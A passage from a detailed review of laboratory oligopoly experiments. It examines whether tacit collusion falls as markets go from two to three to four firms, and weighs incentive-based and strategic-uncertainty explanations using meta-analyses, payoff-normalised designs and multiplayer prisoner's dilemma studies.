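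Davis also ran markets in which sellers had the power to raise prices alone, and he reports that tacit collusion in these markets "moves inversely with concentration". Taken at face value, this reverses the number effect, with more collusion in the less concentrated markets. He thinks the amount of spare capacity explains it. Sellers who can raise prices alone will charge more than the competitive price without colluding, so the Nash price in these markets is high. Prices in a concentrated market can therefore be high for buyers but little above the Nash price.

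### Price and quantity experiments compared

Hanaki and Masiliūnas list five price-setting studies that found less competitive behaviour and higher profits in duopolies than in larger markets: Fouraker and Siegel, Dufwenberg and Gneezy, Orzen, Davis, and Fonseca and Normann. Quantity-setting experiments found the same effect, and the timing also matches where round-by-round results exist. Small and large markets often start out alike, and duopolies become less competitive than larger markets as sellers gain experience.

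Adding a third seller reduces the other two sellers' profits much more when firms set prices than when they set quantities. Trios in the 2004 quantity experiment produced close to the Nash output, which in the worked example still gives them 75% of the collusive profit. Trios in the bidding game earned 13% of the collusive profit over ten rounds, and almost nothing by the end. Restraint weakened a little with each added firm up to five in the quantity experiment, but was almost gone with three in the bidding game.

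Collusion scores also mean different things in the two kinds of market. Four or five quantity-setting firms often produce more than the Nash output, which gives them a score below zero. Price-setting firms with identical goods can hardly score below zero, because they would have to sell at or below cost. Confused, careless or hopeful bidders therefore tend to push the score up, so a small positive score in a price experiment is weak evidence of collusion. A score near zero, like those of the groups of three and four in the bidding game, means that mistaken or hopeful high bids almost never won.

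## What pooled evidence says about three firms against four

Horstmann compared six experiments that included both two-firm and four-firm markets, and the two-firm markets were more collusive in all six. The disputed case is three firms, which matters in practice because mergers in mobile telephony have often reduced the number of operators from four to three, as when O2 merged with E-Plus in Germany.

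*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) concludes that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four. In an earlier version of the study, included in his dissertation, Horstmann concluded that markets with three and four firms are equally competitive.

### Putting unlike experiments on one scale

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies, which is difficult for oligopoly experiments because some record prices, others record quantities, and each has its own demand and costs. The collusion index removes those differences by measuring how far a market has moved from a benchmark, such as the competitive outcome, toward collusion. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, illustrates this with 11 of Fouraker and Siegel's trios, whose total output averaged 48.1 units in the second-to-last round. The competitive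 output was 60 and the collusive output 30, so these trios were (60 − 48.1)/(60 − 30), or 40%, of the way from competition to collusion. Measured from the Nash output of 45 instead of the competitive output, their index is −0.21. The same calculation can be applied to prices, so results from both kinds of experiment can be compared.

Engel's 2007 meta-analysis covered some 150 papers published over half a century. More than 100 of them gave enough detail to calculate an index, and these yielded about 500 settings (his 2006 preprint counted 700). A setting is one combination of market features, such as three firms that choose prices for identical goods and see each other's profits. He found that most features had a statistically significant effect on their own, and many changed the effect of other features.

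These interactions make any single figure for the effect of the number of firms doubtful. In Fouraker and Siegel's complete-information markets, according to Horstmann's figures, adding a third seller cut the score measured relative to Nash from 0.41 to 0.04 when firms chose prices, but barely changed it, from −0.24 to −0.27, when they chose quantities. An average over both kinds of market would describe neither accurately. Even 500 settings are too few to estimate many combinations of features, and in Engel's later study, effects involving several features at once were usually not significant.

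Pooling can also mislead when the data for different market sizes come from different studies. In Horstmann's data, three-firm markets average a score of −0.08 across the seven comparisons of two firms with three, and four-firm markets average 0.02 across the six comparisons of two firms with four. The higher four-firm average doesn't show that four firms collude more than three, because the two averages draw on different mixes of experiments. Four of the seven three-firm comparisons come from quantity experiments, where scores can fall far below zero, and five of the six four-firm comparisons come from price experiments, where they rarely do. A fair comparison has to stay within studies or adjust for the differences between them.

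### Why earlier experiments could not separate three from four

Horstmann began with the usual hypothesis that collusion falls steadily from two firms to three to four, citing Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens's 2013 survey of oligopoly experiments. He found nine studies with usable data that varied the number of firms. Five covered price competition, three quantity competition, and Fouraker and Siegel's covered both. Six of the nine included both two-firm and four-firm markets. The table gives their scores on the index measured from Nash.

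| Study | Firms choose | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolbear and colleagues | Prices | 0.30 | – | −0.04 |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | Prices | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Orzen, fixed matching | Prices | 0.35 | – | −0.03 |
| Davis | Prices | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fonseca and Normann, no talking | Prices | 0.50 | – | 0.06 |
| Huck and colleagues | Quantities | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

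Only three of these studies also ran markets with three firms, and none found less collusion with four firms than with three. In two of them, the bidding game and Davis's markets, collusion among three firms was already close to the lowest possible score, so adding a fourth could hardly reduce it.

The third study could have shown a fall, and its result depends on which rounds and groups are included. The output ratios that Huck and colleagues published for rounds 17 to 25 convert to scores of about 0.06 with three firms and −0.05 with four, which is the expected fall. Horstmann averaged all 25 rounds and got the opposite order. He also had data on eight three-firm groups, two more than the published paper describes.

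Horstmann's signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within studies consistently point one way, could not have given a significant result with only three studies anyway. Even if all three agree, the exact version of the test can't produce a p-value below 0.125. Tests within the individual studies didn't help much either, because each study had only six to eight markets of a given size. The difference between three firms and four had a p-value of 0.44 in Davis's experiment and 0.26 in the 2004 quantity experiment, while the difference between two and three was significant in both.

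Horstmann fitted a regression to 23 averages from all nine studies, ten from two-firm markets, seven from three-firm markets and six from four-firm markets. He allowed the general level of collusion to differ between studies. On a scale where 100 points separate Nash from full collusion, he estimated that collusion falls by 26 points from two firms to three (standard error 5) and by 2 points from three to four (standard error 6). When he gave more weight to the more precise averages, the estimated change from three firms to four became a rise of 3 points.

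The estimated effect of moving from three firms to four is close to zero but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 10. The earlier literature is therefore compatible with no difference between three firms and four, and also with a difference half as large as the one between two and three.

### A larger experiment with equal firms

Horstmann then ran an experiment comparing markets of two, three and four firms under both price and quantity competition. The 212 participants formed 12 markets for each combination of size and competition type, except that a missing participant left only 11 quantity-setting markets of four. The goods were imperfect substitutes, so an extra unit sold by a rival lowered a firm's price by two-thirds as much as an extra unit of its own. The competitive price was 0 and the collusive price 50 for any number of firms.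 In the price-setting markets, the Nash price was 25 with two firms, about 17 with three and 12.5 with four.

The table gives the average scores, including those from a second experiment with unequal firms.

| Market | Index measured from | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, equal firms | Nash | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Quantities, equal firms | Nash | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
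| Prices, unequal firms | Nash | – | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Prices, equal firms | Competitive | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Quantities, equal firms | Competitive | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Prices, unequal firms | Competitive | – | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The four-firm markets were surprisingly collusive. The scores for equal price-setting firms correspond to average prices of about 46 with two firms, 37 with three and 29 with four, so four firms charged more than twice their Nash price. In the six earlier studies, no group of four scored above 0.08. Imperfect substitutes can't fully explain the difference, because Dolbear and colleagues also used them and their groups of four scored −0.04. Collusion evidently varies much more between experiments than between three firms and four.

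All the averages fall at both steps. A regression that combines the price-setting and quantity-setting markets, and allows each market its own starting level and trend, estimates a fall of 20 points at the first step and 14 at the second, measured from Nash. Both standard errors are about 9 points, so only the first fall is statistically significant. Measured by profits instead of prices and quantities, the falls are 26 and 8 points, and again only the first is significant.

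Horstmann summarised this as three and four firms being equally competitive, but warned that a non-significant estimate can hardly prove there is no effect. The warning deserves more weight than the summary because, with a standard error of 9.5 points, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a step only if the true step is at least about 27 points. That is larger than the estimated step from two firms to three, so the experiment would probably have missed a smaller real effect.

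When the score is measured from the competitive outcome, both steps are significant and nearly the same size, at 14 and 13 points. Part of each drop occurs because the Nash price falls as firms are added. From three firms to four, Nash play alone would lower the score by 8 points in price-setting markets and 10 in quantity-setting markets, while the actual falls were 16 and 12. A regulator can conclude that buyers paid less with four firms than with three, but the falls are much weaker evidence that the fourth firm made the others less willing to collude tacitly.

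### Markets with one stronger firm

Real oligopolies often have a dominant firm, such as a former telephone monopoly facing newer rivals. In the dissertation's second experiment, 84 new participants formed 12 price-setting markets of three firms and 12 of four. One firm in each market sold a better product, which made its Nash profit 50% higher than any rival's.

Four unequal firms again scored lower on collusion than three. With collusion measured relative to the Nash outcome, the regressions estimate a difference of 17 points for prices and 10 for profits, and neither is statistically significant. The difference in profits is 14 points and clearly significant when measured relative to the competitive outcome.

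Inequality between firms had a larger effect than adding a fourth firm. It lowered the profit score by 29 points in markets of three and 22 points in markets of four. Horstmann compares this to the effect of going from two firms to three. Three unequal firms scored lower on average than four equal ones (0.33 against 0.43). The effect of inequality on prices was less certain and was significant only in markets of four.

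Theories of fairness predict that unequal partners cooperate less, so Horstmann also gave participants a questionnaire measuring how much they care about other people's earnings. Their answers did not predict how collusively they priced or how much they earned, so a general concern for fairness doesn't seem to explain the result.

### From no difference to a strict decline

The 2018 article has 368 participants, 72 more than the dissertation, and covers unequal firms under quantity competition as well as price competition. Horstmann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research could not show three firms to be more collusive than four, but report evidence that they are, for equal and unequal firms and under both kinds of competition. According to Hanaki and Masiliūnas, two firms scored higher than three, and three higher than four, on two versions of the index in the article's own experiments.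 Its meta-analysis of previous studies found a difference only between two firms and larger markets, so the evidence for a difference between three and four comes from the new experiments.

The article's conclusion is less of a reversal than it looks, because the dissertation's data already pointed in the same direction. The dissertation's two experiments estimate the effect of moving from three firms to four at 14 points with equal firms and 17 with unequal ones. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined effect of 15 points with a standard error of 8, just short of significance at the 5% level. Each experiment was inconclusive alone, but a moderate amount of further data pointing the same way would make the combined estimate significant. The same calculation for profits gives only 9 points, also with a standard error of 8, so the profit result is more fragile.

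On this evidence, the fall in collusion from three firms to four, measured on prices and quantities, is most likely about two-thirds to three-quarters as large as the fall from two to three. Older experiments suggest almost no fall from three to four, but in two of the three that could have shown one, three-firm groups already colluded so little that there was almost no room for it. A fourth firm probably does reduce collusion where three firms still collude a good deal.

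### Publication bias

Researchers are more likely to write up experiments that find an effect, and journals are more likely to publish them. If small experiments that found no difference between two firms and three stayed unpublished, the 26-point estimate from earlier studies is too high. The estimate for three firms against four is less exposed to this bias, because the earlier papers that measured it also found a large difference between two firms and the rest, so they could be published without finding one between three and four.

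Engel found little sign of publication bias in his 2015 sample of 140 papers and working papers, though that sample covers oligopoly experiments in general. Horstmann did not test for it, and nine studies would be too few for an informative test. His own experiment offers a rough check on the first step, because dissertations include results whether or not they are significant. The experiment's estimate of 20 points is only slightly below the 26 from the published studies, so any exaggeration in the published estimate is probably modest.

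His meta-analysis omits Abbink and Brandts's price experiments because he could not obtain the data. The experiments would have been a fourth study with both three-firm and four-firm markets, and their prices stayed high enough that a fall in price between three and four firms could show up.

The 2018 study's publication history is another reason for some caution. The University of Passau, announcing a *working paper on intensity of competition in telecommunications markets*, reported that experiments showed no loss of competition when four firms became three, and called the result particularly relevant to telephone mergers. The dissertation reached the same conclusion, but the journal version reported a difference. Although the additional data may fully explain the change, a result that goes from null to positive before publication needs independent replication more than most.

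## First explanation: more firms weaken the incentive to collude

When a market has more firms, each one gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, while the reward for cheating stays large. That alone could produce the number effect. Four firms might understand each other as well as two do and still fail to collude, because each gains more from cheating relative to the profit it loses later. This explanation is easy to state exactly, since anyone who knows a market's rules can calculate the incentive to collude.

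### The threshold when firms set prices

Suppose *n* firms sell identical goods at the collusive price, and all of them follow grim trigger, so that one price cut ends collusion for good. Call the joint profit at that price Π, which is 2,450 in the worked example. Each firm earns Π/n in every round that collusion lasts. A profit of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), so staying loyal is worth

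(Π/n) / (1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts slightly takes almost all of Π in that round and earns nothing afterwards, because the price drops to cost. Loyalty is worth at least as much as cheating if (Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π. The Π cancels, which leaves

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The critical discount factor is therefore 0.50 with two firms, 0.67 with three, 0.75 with four, 0.80 with five and 0.83 with six. It rises because a firm that cheats takes the whole market however many firms share it, while a firm that keeps colluding earns 1,225 a round in a pair but 408 in a group of six.

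A game that continues after each round with probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so *n* price-setting firms can sustain collusion only if that average is at least *n* rounds.

### The threshold when firms set quantities

In a Cournot market, a firm that cheats can't take the whole market, and firms still earn a profit after collusion collapses. The calculation therefore needs a firm's profit from colluding, its profit from cheating, and its profit after the collapse. Let A be the lowest price at which nobody buys minus the cost of a unit. In the worked example, A is 99.

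- Under collusion, each firm sells A/2n and earns A²/4n.
- At the Nash outcome, each firm earns A²/(n + 1)².
- If one firm cheats, its rivals together still sell (n − 1)A/2n, which leaves it (n + 1)A/2n. Its best reply is half of that, and its profit is the square of its output, (n + 1)²A²/16n².

Cheating brings a one-off gain, the cheating profit minus the collusive profit. It costs the collusive profit minus the Nash profit in every later round, and that loss is worth δ/(1 − δ) times its size today. Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for δ gives

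critical δ = (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − Nash profit).

Putting in the three profits, A² cancels and the result is (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

The Friedman index expresses the same comparison as the ratio of a firm's gain from colluding rather than playing Nash to its gain from cheating on the collusive outcome. The critical discount factor is 1/(1 + index), so a high index means that firms need little patience to sustain collusion. In the linear Cournot market the index is 4n/(n + 1)².

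| Firms | Critical δ, prices | Critical δ, quantities | Gain per round from colluding, quantities | One-off gain from cheating, quantities | Friedman index, quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 136 | 153 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 204 | 272 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 221 | 345 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 218 | 392 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 208 | 425 | 0.49 |

Firms in larger markets have more to gain from colluding than firms in a pair, because the Nash outcome is much worse for them. But the gain from colluding levels off at four firms, while the gain from cheating keeps growing.

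These figures match some of the evidence quite well. A third seller raises the threshold by 0.17 when firms set prices but by only 0.04 when they set quantities, and in the experiments a third seller reduced collusion far more when firms set prices. Each additional firm raises the threshold by less than the one before, which fits the finding that collusion falls most between two firms and three.

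### What the thresholds fail to predict

The threshold only determines whether collusion can be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, collusion can be an equilibrium for up to ten price-setting firms and up to 33 quantity-setting firms. Taken literally, the theory predicts no difference between two firms and six at that discount factor. But in laboratory games that last for dozens or hundreds of rounds, markets with two firms behave differently from markets with four.

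So the explanation must also assume that people respond to how strong the incentive is, not just to whether it passes the threshold. This is plausible, because if participants differ in how easily they are tempted, a larger gain from cheating will tempt more of them, and one cheater is enough to end collusion. But then lowering the discount factor, which makes future profits less valuable, should hurt collusion in the same way as adding a firm.

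Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz (2017), in *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms*, looked for this tradeoff in markets of two, three and four firms with explicit discounting. Output rose and prices fell as the number of firms rose, but higher discount rates did not limit collusion further. The discounting result counts against the repeated-game version of the incentive explanation, though not decisively, because participants may pay less attention to a discount rate than to a rival whose output they can see. The rise in output may not reflect less collusion, since Nash output also rises with the number of firms.

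### An experiment that holds payoffs fixed

A more direct test is to add firms without changing anyone's payoffs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas did this with 360 participants in Nice. They released the study as a discussion paper in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Masiliūnas's author page on RePEc, a database of economics research, lists it only as a working paper.

Their standard markets had two or four firms, and the price was 81 minus total output, with a cost of 1 per unit. In their normalised markets, which had two, three or four firms, each firm's price depended on its own output and on the *average* output of its rivals, which counted three times:

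profit = own output × (80 − own output − 3 × rivals' average output).

In the normalised design, a firm's payoff depends on its own output and three times the average output of its rivals. With four firms this is the same as the standard market, because three times the average of three rivals is their total. With two firms, the single rival's output counts three times, so each firm faces the payoffs of a four-firm market. The collusive, Nash and competitive outputs are 10, 16 and 20 per firm, and the Friedman index is 0.64 instead of the 0.89 of a standard two-firm market. If pairs collude more because two people can coordinate more easily than four, they should still restrict output more than groups of four in this design. If they collude more because their incentive is stronger, the difference should disappear.

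The table gives the output ratio *r* and the average profit per firm, including a fixed subsidy of 130. The experimenters scaled payoffs so that Nash play earned 386 in every market.

| Market | Friedman index | Outputs allowed | *r*, all 20 rounds | *r*, rounds 15–20 | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 firms | 0.89 | 0–50 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 340 |
| Standard, 4 firms | 0.64 | 0–50 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 230 |
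| Normalised, 2 firms | 0.64 | 8–24 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 387 |
| Normalised, 3 firms | 0.64 | 8–24 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 371 |
| Normalised, 4 firms | 0.64 | 8–24 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 372 |

The standard design reproduced the number effect, with a very clear difference between two firms and four. In the normalised design, no pair of market sizes differed significantly in output or profit.

The experiment could have detected an effect, so its null result is informative. In the regression on the normalised markets, which made up 96 of the 129, the difference in *r* between two firms and four was 0.02 (95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.05), compared with 0.28 in the standard design. On the collusion index measured from Nash, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 15 points. The fall from two equal firms to four in Horstmann's dissertation was 34 points.

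There is a precedent in public goods games, where participants decide how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone in the group. Isaac and Walker found in 1988 that people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four. Each person's return on a contributed unit was also lower in the larger groups, and when the experimenters held that return constant, the effect of group size disappeared. Hanaki and Masiliūnas modelled their design on this comparison, although they note that later public goods experiments had more mixed results.

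### Noisy best replies

Grim trigger plays no part in how Hanaki and Masiliūnas explain their results. They use quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The chance that a participant picks a particular output is proportional to

exp(λ × expected profit from that output),

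where λ measures how sensitive people are to money. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the Nash outcome. At λ = 1.5, with profit in euros, an option worth one euro more than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth ten cents more is only 1.16 times as likely. It is an equilibrium because each participant's expectations about the others take their mistakes into account.

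Mistakes push average output towards the middle of the range the experimenter allows. In the standard markets, where the range was 0 to 50, someone choosing at random would sell 25 on average, which is 0.94 times the Nash output in a two-firm market but 1.56 times the Nash output in a four-firm market. *r* would therefore vary greatly with the number of firms even if participants neither understood the game nor thought of colluding.

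Participants have little financial incentive to cut output once overproduction starts. If three rivals average 30 units each, the price is zero. The best reply is to sell nothing, which earns 130 points, but selling 30 units still earns 100, only 20 cents less. In the standard four-firm markets, a participant's rivals sold more than 80 units in total in more than a fifth of the rounds. Selling nothing was the best choice in all of those rounds, but participants chose it only about 2% of the time.

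At λ = 1.5, the model gives average outputs of 26.8 with two firms and 20.6 with four. These correspond to *r* values of 1.00 and 1.29, very close to the observed 1.02 and 1.30. The agreement is partly a result of how Hanaki and Masiliūnas chose this λ, which is near the value that fits the data best. But they also estimated λ separately for the two standard markets and got 1.4 and 1.5, so a single level of carelessness accounts for both.

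In the normalised markets, allowed outputs ranged from 8 to 24, with the Nash output of 16 in the middle, so mistakes cancel out on average. The model therefore predicts almost the same *r* for every market size, with pairs slightly less collusive.

Mistakes can make the number of firms matter in price-setting markets with identical goods too, as in the "noise bidder" calculation for Dufwenberg and Gneezy's bidding game.

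Quantal response equilibrium fits the spread of choices less well. Participants in the normalised pairs chose more extreme outputs, high and low, than participants in groups of three or four. Fitting this spread requires a λ of 4.7 for groups of four, 2.5 for groups of three and −0.3 for pairs. The negative value would mean that people slightly preferred options that earned them less.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest that participants chose outputs according to how often they would have been the best reply, and ignored how much was at stake. One rival's output varies more than the average output of three rivals, so an extreme output is more often the best reply in a two-firm market. A model based on this idea fits four of the five kinds of market better. It does worse in the standard four-firm market, where it predicts that participants will often sell nothing.

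### The range and the labels

The normalised design restored equal payoffs, but its other changes may have been what mattered. The four-firm markets had the same demand, costs and payoffs in both designs, and differed only in the range of outputs and the numbers on the screen. Yet *r* was 1.30 in one design and 1.00 in the other, a gap as large as the entire effect of the number of firms in the standard markets.

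The incentive to collude did change for pairs. Their Friedman index fell from 0.89 to 0.64, but *r* went only from 1.02 to 0.98, a slight move in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. The narrower range may have hidden some loss of restraint, because it also kept pairs from overproducing wildly. Still, the number effect disappeared mainly because four-firm markets stopped overproducing, even though their incentive to collude had not changed.

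The numbers on the screen had an effect of their own. Participants in the normalised markets did not see outputs of 8 to 24 but choices labelled 0 to 16. For half of them a higher label meant higher output, and for the other half it meant lower output. Averaged over all 20 rounds, *r* was:

| Labels | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher label, higher output | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
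| Higher label, lower output | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Reversing the labels changed *r* by 0.09, almost five times the estimated difference between two firms and four. On the collusion index that is 24 points, about the size of the change Horstmann found between two firms and three. Part of the reason is that participants liked the number 10, which stood for an output of 18 (above Nash) under the first set of labels and 14 (below Nash) under the second. They also preferred high labels in general, and chose 16 more often than 0 whichever outputs the two labels represented. The effect of reversing the labels weakened with experience, and in rounds 15 to 20 it was significant within the three-firm markets but not within the other two market sizes.

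Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the effect of the number of firms on collusion comes from "incentives or salience", where salience covers both eye-catching numbers and the position of the key outcomes in the range. Their data support salience more than incentives. They recommend that competition authorities worry less about the number of firms and more about mergers that change incentives, but the experiment doesn't isolate incentives well enough to support this advice.

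### Limits of the test

Average output was not meaningfully below the Nash level in any of the five kinds of market. The standard pairs produced slightly more than the Nash quantity and earned 340 points, compared with the 386 they would have earned by producing it. In this experiment, the number of firms affected how much they overproduced, so the study is better at explaining why four firms overproduce than why some pairs restrict output. In the 2004 experiment by Huck and colleagues, by contrast, pairs produced less than the Nash quantity on average.

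Because averages can hide a few collusive markets, Hanaki and Masiliūnas also counted the rounds in which a participant's output was closer to the collusive level than to the Nash level. In the normalised markets, the average was 5.8 rounds out of 20 with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four, and pairs scored significantly higher than either larger group. In the standard markets, there was no difference (5.2 and 5.1). When they classified the total output of each market instead, pairs were collusive significantly more often than groups of four in both designs:

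| Design | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3 | – | 5.1 |
| Normalised | 9.0 | 8.1 | 3.7 |

By this measure the number effect survives normalisation. Some pairs may have coordinated, even with the payoffs of a four-firm market. But the effect could also come from the wider spread of choices in pairs, since the normalised pairs also chose competitive outputs more often than groups of four did. Hanaki and Masiliūnas add that market totals are a biased guide, because a group of four only counts as collusive if most of its members hold back at once. Checking whether both firms in a market kept output low for several rounds in a row would help decide between these explanations, since mistakes would not line up like that.

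The normalised pairs also faced an unusual market, in which a rival's unit lowered a firm's price three times as much as the firm's own unit did. This is hard to find in any real industry. It meant that two firms could earn more by taking turns than by both restricting output equally. If one sold 8 and the other 16, they would average 546 points, compared with 530 at the symmetric collusive outcome. The experimenters set the minimum output at 8 to make taking turns less attractive, and no pair managed it.

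The game had a known last round and therefore no collusive equilibrium, so the thresholds derived above don't apply, and the Friedman index is only a rough measure of temptation. The experiment can show that single-round payoffs and noise are enough to produce a number effect in *r*, but it provides little evidence on whether larger groups collude less because future punishment deters them less.

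Twenty rounds is also short. Pairs in the 1,200-round markets of Oechssler and colleagues took longer than that to become collusive, so pairs with four-firm payoffs might become the more collusive group in a longer game. Martinez Martinez and Normann avoid the problem of the known ending by studying an infinitely repeated game in which the payoffs and the minimum discount factor stay constant as the number of players grows.

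## Second explanation: more firms make cooperation riskier

At a discount factor of 0.9, the six-firm Cournot market in the worked example has an equilibrium in which all the firms collude and another in which they all sell the Nash quantity. Each firm has to choose its output without knowing which of the two its rivals are aiming for, and a firm that holds back while the others compete earns less than it would by competing. Economists call this doubt about rivals' choices strategic uncertainty. It can rise with the number of firms even when payoffs stay the same.

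Suppose a firm thinks that each rival will cooperate with probability 0.8, that the rivals decide independently, and that collusion works only if all of them cooperate. The probability that collusion succeeds is then 0.8 with one rival, 0.51 with three, and 0.33 with five. Even though the firm trusts each rival equally, it might reasonably try to collude with one rival but not with five.

### The break-even belief

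To work out how much trust a firm needs, suppose that every firm either follows grim trigger or sells the Nash quantity in every round. Let *p* be the probability that any given rival follows grim trigger. A firm that follows it earns less in the first round than it would by competing. In return it gets the extra profit from collusion in all later rounds, but only if all *n* − 1 rivals also follow grim trigger, which happens with probability pⁿ⁻¹. Trying to collude pays if

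pⁿ⁻¹ × (collusive profit − Nash profit) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ expected loss in the first round.

The break-even belief is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal. A low value means that trying to collude is a safe bet. In the worked example, the figures at δ = 0.9 are:

| Firms | Critical discount factor | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
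| 5 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

A firm in a pair should try to collude even if it thinks there is only a 6% chance that its rival will do the same. The attempt costs the firm 68 once if the rival competes, but earns it 136 more in every later round if the rival cooperates. A firm in a group of six should try only if it thinks each of its five rivals is more likely than not to cooperate.

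Weaker incentives explain almost none of this rise in the break-even belief. If a pair played for the payoffs of a four-firm market, as in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's normalised design, its break-even belief would be 0.03, slightly below that of an ordinary pair. The belief rises to 0.39 with four firms because each firm needs three rivals to cooperate instead of one.

The break-even belief has predicted cooperation well in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. In 2018, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled two-player experiments on this game and found little cooperation when the break-even belief was above one half, and more cooperation the further it fell below that.

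### Two to nine players with the same payoffs

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) ran prisoner's dilemmas with two, three, four, six and nine players. Each player earned 14 points a minute if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. In the basic version, called neutral, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. A player in a larger group earned the average of what they would have earned against each of the others separately. These four payoffs were the same for every group size, so the critical discount factor was always one half.

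Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Their screens showed what share of the group was cooperating, but not which players were. The computer ended each game at random, after 60 seconds on average, so the discount factor was far above the critical one. A session usually had 24 participants, who played 21 games and changed groups before each one.

Cooperation fell with every increase in group size. Pairs cooperated 57% of the time on average and groups of nine 13%, and each extra player lowered cooperation by about 5 percentage points. The drop between three players and four was sharper than these averages suggest. Pairs and trios often reached full cooperation, and they improved with practice, cooperating more in the last seven games than in the first seven by 29 points for pairs and 45 points for trios. Groups of four or more did not improve, hardly ever reached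 full cooperation, and lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

Two further versions of the game each changed one payoff. The defensive version lowered the payoff from cooperating alone, and the offensive version raised the payoff from defecting alone. The last column of the table compares cooperation in each version with cooperation in the neutral version, across all group sizes.

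| Version | Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | Critical discount factor | Break-even belief, 2 players | 4 players | 9 players | Cooperation, compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.45 | – |
| Defensive | 18 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.48 | −9 points |
| Offensive | 22 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −12 points |

The defensive version most directly supports the idea that risk matters. It differs from the neutral version only in how much a lone cooperator loses. That loss has no effect on the critical discount factor, yet people cooperated less. The offensive version fits less well, because it produced the least cooperation even though its break-even beliefs are lower than the defensive version's at every group size. The temptation to cheat therefore seems to matter in its own right, as the incentive explanation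 predicts. Group size also mattered less in both of these versions than in the neutral one, and in the offensive version Martinez-Martinez and Normann could not statistically distinguish its effect from zero.

The break-even beliefs predict the direction of the group-size effect much better than they predict the amount of cooperation. In a group of four, cooperating was worthwhile for a player who gave each rival more than a 12% chance of cooperating, and the two-player experiments suggest that such groups should have cooperated a great deal. One possible reason they didn't is that the calculation assumes players can respond to a defection within a tenth of a second. If they need five seconds to notice and react, which is only a guess, the break-even belief in the neutral game rises to 9% for pairs, 30% for trios, 45% for groups of four and 74% for groups of nine. These values are more consistent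 with how much the participants cooperated.

Participants' questionnaire answers give this explanation mixed support. People who described themselves as more trusting cooperated more, as expected if cooperating depends on trusting the others. But people more willing to take risks cooperated less, which is odd if cooperating is the risky choice. These estimates also rest on only three sessions for each way of choosing, and the participants in a session all influenced one another.

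### When players can cooperate a little

In three of the six sessions, participants used a slider to choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. The slider lowered cooperation, even though it let cautious players start with a little and build up as others responded. For the neutral game, halfway through a session, the estimated drop from the regression was about 25 points among pairs and 17 among groups of four. There was almost no drop in groups of nine, where cooperation was already low. With the slider, only a few pairs ever reached full cooperation, and the effect of each extra player shrank from 5 points to about 1.

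Neither explanation predicts this. In the neutral game, the critical discount factor and the break-even belief are the same whatever degree of cooperation the players aim for. Martinez-Martinez and Normann think that too few players were willing to make the sacrifice of raising their cooperation first. A slider may also make cheating hard to recognise. With two choices, a defection is obvious, but a player who moves the slider from 90% to 70% might be cheating, retaliating or experimenting. Firms in most market experiments choose from a wide range of prices or quantities, so they have the same problem.

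### Trading off group size against the cost of cooperating

If doubt about rivals causes the number effect, a larger group should behave like a smaller one once the gain from defecting is small enough to offset the extra doubt. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* with groups of two, four and ten. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player learned after each round only whether all the others had cooperated. Cooperating earned $20 if they all had. If at least one had defected, it earned $2 in one version of the game and $10 in the other. Defecting earned $9 more than cooperating in the first version and $1 more in the second, whatever the others did.

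The game continued after each round with probability 0.75, so it lasted three more rounds on average after the first. In each of those rounds, players earned $20 if cooperation succeeded and $11 if everyone defected, so successful cooperation gained them $27 in total. An attempt to cooperate that costs $9 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others cooperate is at least 9/27, or one third. If the attempt costs $1, a chance of 1/27 is enough.

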